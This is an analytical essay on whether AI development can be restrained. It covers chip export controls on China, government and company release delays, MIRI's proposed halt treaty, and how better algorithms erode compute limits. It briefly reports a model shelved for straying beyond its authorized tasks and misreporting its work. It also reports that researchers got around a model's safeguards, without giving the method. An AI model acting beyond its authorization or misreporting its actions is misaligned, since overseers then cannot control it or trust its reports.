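Barnett and colleagues propose that efforts to prevent a technology fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute. None of the seven cases clearly contradicts this rule. Cloning, nuclear power, biological weapons and geoengineering each lacked at least one of these features, and the biologists at Asilomar never meant to give up recombinant DNA. Only nuclear weapons and strong encryption come close to having all these features, and people built both.

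Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works, look like a better counterexample. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Yet nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had been approved. The gain would have gone mostly to the public, while a company that broke the rules could have lost its reputation and perhaps its business. AI Impacts considers this doubt about who would profit the biggest reason to question whether its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The trials fail to refute the rule only because it is limited to advantages "to those who adopt it".

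The evidence for the rule is also thin. Barnett and colleagues add two more failures, the attempts of Catholic monarchies to control printing and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery. That makes four failures in four attempts. If we start with no idea how often such restraint fails, and treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n failures in n attempts the chance that the next one fails is

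(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With four failures, this gives 5/6, or about 83%. The true figure could be lower, because Barnett and colleagues picked cases that suited their argument.

In all four cases, the authorities were trying to control something that already existed. No group of governments agreed to give up the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, came in 1946, after Hiroshima, and it failed. The cases support the claim that a powerful technology is hard to contain once someone has it, but they hardly test whether the countries able to build it could agree not to.

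The history of nuclear weapons also counts against a stronger claim in the same essay, that any nation refusing AI will quickly fall far behind. Germany, Japan and South Korea gave up nuclear weapons and became some of the richest countries in the world. However, they had American protection, and a country without AI would need a similar arrangement, such as access to an ally's systems.

### Is cloning just too slow?

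Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a real counterexample. But they argue that cloning would take many decades, or even centuries, to bring a meaningful competitive advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible.

The slow and uncertain payoff from human cloning is a convincing explanation for why governments did not pursue it. A state that had cloned its best physicist in 1998 would now have a 28-year-old who might not have chosen physics. But a private customer who wanted a baby would have had to wait only about nine months. Fertility clinics found customers soon after the first birth from in vitro fertilization in 1978, and cloning could have created a similar market. The absence of such a market shows that laws, medical risk and disapproval can defeat a modest private demand. It is much weaker evidence that they could stop a technology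 that would make its owner rich or militarily dominant.

Thirty years without a cloned child is too short a period to show that restraint on human cloning will last. Suppose the chance that someone produces a cloned child is the same every year. If it were 10%, the chance of going thirty years without one would be about 4%, so the record is good evidence that the yearly chance is lower. But if it were 2%, the chance would be 55%. We therefore can't use the record so far to distinguish lasting restraint from a 2% yearly chance, which would make a cloned child more likely than not within another 35 years.

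### Missing cases

AI Impacts and Maas searched for examples of restraint, so their lists can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Ogburn and Thomas's catalog of multiple inventions has the same selection problem. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of attempts to restrain technologies chosen without regard to whether they succeeded.

Other cases of restraint are little known because they succeeded. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but few people have heard that the physicist Edward Teller wanted a 10-gigaton weapon. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and it was never built. Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint because abandoned projects like this one are forgotten or remain secret.

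It is also difficult to judge what an abandoned technology would have been worth. People may decide afterward that it was never practical when nobody tried hard enough to find out. They can just as easily overestimate its value. Maas suggests that electric cars lost popularity in the early 1900s partly because buyers considered gasoline cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave a short range. Grace herself wonders whether biological and chemical weapons "just aren't useful", in which case giving them up required little restraint.

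### Where AI fits

AI resembles the restrained technologies most closely during training. Robichaud compares computing power to the uranium and plutonium in a bomb, because developers need a lot of it and others can locate the large computer clusters that provide it. Local opposition, which stopped nuclear plants and geoengineering tests, is also growing toward data centers. Americans now fear them more than nuclear plants, according to Fortune (2026), mainly because of noise, traffic, water use and electricity bills. These objections are to the buildings, not AI, so a developer might satisfy them by building somewhere else.

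Another difference might make restraint easier. In the cases AI Impacts studied, the people holding back would have escaped most of the harm, but an AI company's owners and staff would die with everyone else if their system destroyed humanity. Barnett made this point in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), which argues for restraint. He concluded that developers are choosing the balance of risk and benefit they prefer and are not trapped in a race. If he is right, convincing them that the risk is higher than they think could change what they do, though he presumably doubts that they are underestimating it.

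Commercially, AI is much closer to encryption. Maas found that restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. AI companies already sell each new model, and several of them compete. AI Impacts expects developers to capture more of the value of AI than anyone could from nuclear power or geoengineering. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology is. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it almost for free, as people did with Zimmermann's program.

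AI Impacts also warns that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a data center is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. The risks of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, so Italy could reduce its own risk even while France kept building. But a single advanced AI system might endanger every country, including those that had refused to build one. Partial restraint, like that on nuclear power, would therefore not be enough. Restraint would also have to take effect before anyone had a finished model to copy.

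## Have laws and company decisions changed the pace of AI so far?

No major government has banned the development of advanced AI, but since 2022 governments and companies have often slowed, redirected or sped up parts of it. These decisions are small tests of the inevitability thesis. Some affect research by limiting what developers can train. Others affect only when customers get a finished model and what they can do with it, and a developer waiting to release one model can usually keep training the next.

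### Keeping advanced chips from China

The largest intervention so far is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to send China the best AI processors and the machines that make them. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers slower versions that the rule didn't cover. One of them, the H800, did arithmetic as fast as Nvidia's best processor, the H100, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later BIS extended the rules to these chips. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the new rules also covered more kinds of chip-making equipment and required licenses to send it to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

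The government has both tightened and loosened the controls since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Quartz (2026) reported that this decision may have let Chinese companies obtain Nvidia's newest processors through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance stating that such sales had needed a license all along. BIS had also relaxed one restriction in January 2026, when, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it began considering sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

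Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia processors in other countries' data centers without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds license requirements for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operators.

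"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score, so the limit is well below what a leading model needs. Linked data centers count as one, so a customer can't get around the limit by splitting a training run between connected buildings. A customer could still rent small amounts in several unconnected places, but that would be more useful for running finished models than for training a large one.

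Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, so most of the rule's effect would come after December 2026.

### What happened to Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. Soon afterward DeepSeek released V3 and then R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia designed to satisfy the first version of the controls, so its success is better evidence that this version was too weak than that the controls had failed, the conclusion many people drew. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on processors from the Chinese company Huawei.

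Moonshot, another Chinese developer, still depended on American hardware in 2026. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company was looking for more of Nvidia's advanced processors for a model much larger than Kimi K3, its latest. Moonshot normally puts out a major release about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot may find other suppliers, but this forecast gives some idea of how much it relies on rented chips.

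The same article reports that Z.AI had already missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship, GLM-5.5. This was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many adjustable numbers as were planned for GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. If so, better methods are making up for part of the shortage.

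Smuggling has weakened the export controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is roughly 750,000 processors if each needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Part of the evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan reports with China. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears as trade between the two only in China's figures. Some of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may export, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, which suggests AI hardware.

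The November rule had some effect almost immediately. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks froze loans for data centers there. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's newest processors had fallen 7% since the end of October. The price may have fallen for other reasons. If American developers take over the capacity, the rule will slow Chinese companies and help their competitors a little. That would suit the government, since BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to protect American security and technological leadership and doesn't mention slowing AI in general.

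Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, but its companies would probably have trained larger models and run more experiments, because they had the money and skilled staff to buy and use far more chips. The controls also gave Huawei a protected market at home and Chinese officials a strong reason to subsidize domestic chips. That could make China harder to restrain in the 2030s, even if the controls have slowed it in the 2020s.

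### Why a three-month gap doesn't settle the question

An open-weight model is one whose trained numbers anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far such models trail the best closed ones by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models could complete and found a similar gap of about 4.4 months.

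It is tempting to conclude that four years of export controls achieved almost nothing. But when the frontier is moving quickly, even a severe shortage of chips produces only a short lag. In the earlier example, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If a developer uses the same methods as the leader but has only a fifth of the compute, it reaches each level about eight months later. The formula for the lag in years is

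lag = ln(shortage) / ln(yearly growth)

where the shortage is the leader's compute divided by the follower's.

| Leader's compute relative to follower's (illustration) | Lag if effective compute grows 12-fold a year | Lag if it grows 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 3.3 months | 6 months |
| 5 times as much | 7.8 months | 13.9 months |
| 10 times as much | 11.1 months | 19.9 months |

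If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a lag of 93 days means the leader has 1.9 times as much. If Moonshot's actual shortage of chips is larger than that, it must be making up the difference some other way, most likely by copying. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, which began with early scaling, models that reason before answering, and agents. Each time, a closed developer moved ahead and others worked out how. With each new era, the time open models took to match the first closed model halved. A gap measured late in an era is therefore weak evidence of who could start the next one.

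Z.AI's trouble with distillation also supports the earlier point that followers might slow down if the leaders did, because they would have less to copy.

Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford. So the gap depends on much more than access to chips. It also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, although its capabilities hadn't changed. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is wider.

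The small gap shows that the controls, as the United States has enforced them, have not kept China years behind. But we can't tell from the gap whether Moonshot would have matched or passed Anthropic without them.

### American control over releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Trump administration, which had resisted most AI regulation, then began drafting an order on the most capable models. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that an early draft would have asked developers for up to 90 days' access. The president withdrew it in May, reportedly because he thought it would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. The order he signed on June 2 asks for up to 30 days' access, so concern about competition weakened the policy but didn't prevent it.

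Participation is voluntary, and the executive order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The government gets the model before the developer shares it with trusted partners, who usually get it before the public. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Anthropic had just released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyberdefense partners. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company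 had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that the order therefore did little for security. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting that test result, but GPT-5.5 did stay available throughout. The clearest lasting change to the model was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

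Cody adds that controls on models are much harder to maintain than controls on chips, because models are so easy to copy. That is true of stolen or published models. For example, the government couldn't have taken Kimi K3.1 Pro offline worldwide once people had downloaded it. But Anthropic ran Fable on computers it controlled, so one government letter was enough to take it offline everywhere.

The order also changed what other companies did. OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that approval for a broad launch was reported on July 8. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,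 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Conner considers the result a licensing system in practice. If so, the United States took only a few months to acquire the power to hold back new models, without a new law and under a president who had promised to remove obstacles to AI.

These measures affected release and use, but there is no public sign that they slowed research much. The June order did also apply to Anthropic's foreign employees and may have disrupted some of their work.

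### Models that companies held back or changed

Companies have also delayed models voluntarily. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it worried about misuse. During that time, two graduate students built and published a similar model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Replicating a leading model would now cost far more, so competitors couldn't replace a withheld model as easily, but several of them already have comparable models.

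OpenAI made a similar decision in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explains that the model did worse than the previous one on tests of whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

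Customers therefore waited about a month longer for a new model. OpenAI accepted this delay even though Anthropic was selling strong rival models, so competition doesn't force a company to release everything it trains. But the decision is weak evidence about a longer pause, because OpenAI could expect a replacement soon and its researchers kept working.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. This is one of the few cases where the effect of a decision is fairly clear, because Moonshot compared the model with and without the material. The effect may not last, however, since the weights are public and someone else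 could train the model on the missing material.

### Europe and local limits on data centers

European rules, mainly privacy law, have delayed the use of some AI products. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks, and Google released its chatbot in the European Union nearly four months later than in Britain and the United States. Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 and released it there in March 2025.

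The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. These developers have to document their models, and those who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train one also have to assess and reduce serious risks. It would be hard to show that the Act has slowed research at the frontier. American companies still train their largest models and can sell them outside the EU, and Europe had few companies near the frontier even before the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, partly because companies had complained about the burden.

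Limits on data centers affect the supply of compute more directly. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used too much land and electricity, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers built many across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Ireland's grid operator has also refused most new connections around Dublin for years. In the United States, a research project called Data Center Watch estimated in 2025 that local opposition had blocked projects worth about $18 billion and delayed others worth about $46 billion. Some of those projects will have moved elsewhere, as they did from Singapore. A local limit mostly changes where companies build, unless so many places adopt limits that companies run out of good alternatives.

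### Policies that speed AI up

Governments have done at least as much to encourage AI as to slow it. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided a tax credit and $39 billion in subsidies for making chips in the United States. TSMC received $6.6 billion of the subsidies for its factories in Arizona. It had announced the first of these factories in 2020, so the Act wasn't the only reason for the expansion, though it probably helped make it larger. Some of the chips made in Arizona may replace ones that TSMC would otherwise have made in Taiwan, so the world's supply may grow by less than the Arizona factories produce.

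In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. This helps most on federal land, since builders elsewhere depend largely on local governments and electric utilities. Another order in December 2025 aimed to override or penalize state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome, so that the country "wins the AI race", as the law firm DWT (2025) describes it. Any direct effect is hard to measure, but the order might have discouraged states from passing stricter laws.

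China has used subsidies to offset the American controls. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese processors. These processors needed more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so they would have been expensive to run without the subsidy. The subsidy makes it cheaper for developers to do without American chips, but it doesn't provide the advanced manufacturing machines that China still lacks.

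Public computing centers let people train models that no company would pay for. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that used public supercomputers to train a national model and published its weights, data and training code. The largest version has 70 billion adjustable numbers and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per adjustable number for each token, so this version required about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the estimate for GPT-4, a model from two years earlier. Researchers gained a model they could study completely, but it didn't advance the frontier. To do that, a government would have to spend on the scale of the largest companies.

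### Comparing the delays with the speed of progress

METR most recently estimated that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. We can use that rate to calculate how much the best models elsewhere would improve during each delay.

| Decision | Delay | Mainly affected | Growth in the longest time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 12 days | Release | 8% |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | Use | 13% |
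| Review under the June order | Up to 30 days | Release | 21% |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | About a month | Release | about 21% |
| Review in the abandoned draft | Up to 90 days | Release | 77% |
| Moonshot's expected delay without overseas compute | Six months or more per model | Research and release | 3.2-fold |

Delaying a release by a few weeks matters more now than it did in 2023, because models improve so much in that time. But if the developer keeps doing research during the delay, its next model can be about as good as it would have been anyway.

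The effect of a lower rate of progress grows over time. If Moonshot's models improved 3.2-fold with each release, four releases in two years would improve them about 100-fold, while two would improve them only about tenfold. This comparison probably overstates the loss, since Moonshot would have more time to improve each model and could still copy from faster companies. Even so, restricting the compute available for research could have a much larger effect than adding a month of testing before each release.

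None of these laws or company decisions has noticeably slowed the leading American AI companies. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, and that length began doubling in roughly half the time even as governments and companies took more of these measures. If the measures slowed the most advanced AI at all, more money, more compute and better methods more than made up for it.

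## Could a deliberate halt last while chips and algorithms improve?

A deliberate halt would stop developers everywhere from training stronger models, going much further than any measure governments have tried. The most detailed design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Similar ideas go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drew on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

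### Limits on training, chips and research

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Its draft therefore limits the compute used in training. The last column below gives the time each amount would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors running at full speed.

| Operations used in training | Rule in MIRI's draft | Time on 16 H100s |
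|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with a few exceptions | More than two years |

The upper limit is low. OpenAI used about twenty times that much compute to train GPT-4, and DeepSeek used about three times that much to train V3. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit, but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ operations. MIRI accepts that no agreement could take back models people have already downloaded.

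Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to hand over the code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

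Governments would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The agreement could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, sometimes above the upper limit. No government has adopted the draft, and MIRI says the political will for it doesn't exist. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and building up to the full agreement.

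A slowdown would allow more development than a halt. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario, as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this proposal, called Plan A, companies in several countries would keep building stronger models, but slowly and under a verified international deal, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that he and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%.

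### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would ban AI systems based on their capabilities. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore cover advanced AI as well as machines far more capable than people. It would be permanent, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

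The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans before development and need approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI systems.

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit but not a ban based on capabilities, which applies however little compute a system took to train. However, somebody has to decide which systems have the forbidden capabilities, and a developer may not know whether its system has them until training is over.

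The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to automate AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors' press release says today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would make it illegal to possess or fund models that companies already use. Some supporters may want that, but it goes much further than preventing a future machine.

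In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to this.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Casar has said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) should be a priority for the next Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo,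 2026) reports that legislators in Britain have also proposed a ban.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

The main technical objection to a compute limit is that it doesn't fix what people can build. As methods improve, a developer who obeys the limit can train a stronger model every year. Suppose that when a halt begins, advanced AI would take 1,000 times as much compute as the limit allows. If efficiency then grows by a factor of g each year, the number of years until developers can build it within the limit is

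ln(1,000) / ln(g)

If efficiency triples every year, the shortfall closes in about 6 years. If it grows by half, this takes about 17 years.

| Shortfall when the halt begins | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | Doubles | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 11 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 17 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 34 years | 20 years | 13 years |

Nobody knows the true shortfall. If it were 1,000-fold under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, advanced AI would take 10²⁷ operations with current methods. If the largest training runs have grown at least fourfold a year since GPT-4, they had passed 10²⁷ operations by late 2026 without producing advanced AI. The shortfall is therefore probably larger than 1,000-fold, though a higher limit would reduce it.

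If a halt limits the number of operations a developer may use, cheaper chips help only those who break the limit. Suppose a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year and algorithmic efficiency triples annually. The cost of reaching a given capability in secret then falls about fourfold a year, so a project that would cost $10 billion at the start of a halt would cost about $9 million five years later. If algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50% a year, the project would still cost about $290 million after five years. These estimates assume that the secret project can buy the new chips and learn the new methods.

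### Why a 13-fold fall in cost is a different measurement

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure covers the cost of getting answers from a finished model, not the cost of training it. A 1,000-fold shortfall would close in under three years if training efficiency improved at the same rate, but the estimate doesn't show whether it does.

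The costs of training and running a model can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, which makes training more expensive but every later answer cheaper. Distillation also produces small models that are cheap to run, but their price doesn't include the cost of the large models they learned from. Cheaper chips, better software for running models and smaller profit margins also lower prices.

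The rate also varies widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studies the same kind of price, cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a particular capability becomes cheap.

The amount of computing needed to run a model still matters during a halt. If it falls to a tenth, people can run ten times as many copies on the chips they are allowed to keep, and could use some of them for AI research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. During a halt, though, developers of open models would have no new frontier models to copy.

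### Lowering the limit

Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limit. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower it immediately for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

If efficiency tripled every year, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year to keep the same capabilities out of reach. After six years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have fallen to about 1.4 × 10²¹, which 16 H100s can perform in a day. Governments would also have to register smaller clusters, and the registration threshold would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor consumers' computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

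If algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50% a year, the limit after six years would be about 9 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in two months. The threshold for clusters wouldn't fall below one H100 for almost seven years. So whether governments can keep adjusting the limit depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers would lose access to large experiments. Companies would also have less reason to pay for methods they couldn't use in a large training run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress, though it also describes algorithmic innovations as important.

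MIRI wants to restrict the research too, rather than rely on this slowdown, partly because progress can come in jumps. It cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limit would hardly affect it. Both kinds of change are hard to predict from past average rates of progress.

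Existing models could also do some of the research. MIRI's draft aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI development, because after that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. It was easier to assume a halt would come in time in November 2025 than a year later, when agents were already doing part of OpenAI's research. A halt that began in 2027 would probably need rules about using existing models for AI research, which inspectors would find harder to enforce than a limit on training.

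### Is a temporary halt worth having?

A temporary halt can still be useful. Ten more years would give researchers time to work on aligning AI with its builders' aims, and governments time to prepare for mass unemployment or new weapons. MIRI thinks even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be long enough.

A halt would also make people wait longer for any medicines and other benefits that stronger AI could bring, and someone who thinks the danger is small would say the wait isn't worth it. A slowdown might delay those benefits less than a halt would. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that economic output could still double every year under Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox report that he also puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, so even the plan's supporters don't think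 that ten extra years would make AI safe.

Extra time is less useful if researchers can't study the systems they worry about. Much of what people know about deceptive or reckless models comes from testing them, and a safety method that works on a 2026 model might fail on a much stronger one. But researchers understand existing models so poorly that they still have plenty of work for several years.

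### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

Some opponents of a halt worry about "overhang", meaning that chips and algorithms would keep improving while nobody could use them for large training runs. When the halt ended, developers could use all the improvements at once. Several years of progress might then happen in a few months, leaving little time to study the models in between.

Suppose a halt lasts five years and algorithmic efficiency grows by half each year. With cheaper chips as well, a developer could then train a model with about 34 times as much effective compute on the same budget. If effective compute was growing twelvefold a year before the halt, this increase equals about 1.4 years of progress at that rate. If algorithmic efficiency instead tripled each year, the increase would be about 1,100-fold, or 2.8 years of progress.

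| Effective compute five years later (illustration) | Compared with the start |
|---|---|
| No halt, 12-fold growth a year | about 250,000 times |
| Halt, efficiency triples each year | about 1,100 times |
| Halt, efficiency grows by half each year | about 34 times |

In both cases, the first large model after the halt would be weaker than the one developers would have built by then without it. A jump could cancel part of the delay, but not all of it unless the halt made research faster. The overhang argument is therefore a stronger objection to ending a halt suddenly than to having one. Governments could raise the limit in steps and require tests after each step, though competition might push them to hurry.

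The calculation also assumes that chips keep improving at the usual rate. AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, and if they couldn't train bigger models, they would probably order fewer. Chip makers would then have less money for research. But companies could still use chips to run existing models, and if that business kept growing, more chips would be available when the halt ended than when it began.

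A limit on hardware would reduce the overhang directly. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. But it would not restrict data centers abroad, and Singapore's experience suggests that builders would look for sites there.

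### What inspectors could see

Large data centers are hard to hide. They take a long time to build, use as much electricity as a city and give off heat that satellites can detect. Chip makers' sales records could also show where new chips go. Rodriguez and Cox cite estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare. Equipment to monitor them would initially cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center. These figures come from an account of the case for Plan A, so they may be optimistic, but even several times that cost would be small compared with what companies spend on AI.

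The remaining 1% could still be enough to break a strict limit. A cluster like the one DeepSeek used to train V3 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three weeks while using about 4 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory. Inspectors probably couldn't find it from satellite images or electricity records, so they would have to trace the chips or learn about the project from someone who worked on it.

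Tracing new chips is easier than finding ones already sold. If Nanos and colleagues are right about smuggling, the restricted chips in China could fill more than 350 clusters of that size. The export controls had no inspectors inside China, so an agreement with Chinese cooperation should do better. But when it began, many chips would already be in places nobody has publicly recorded.

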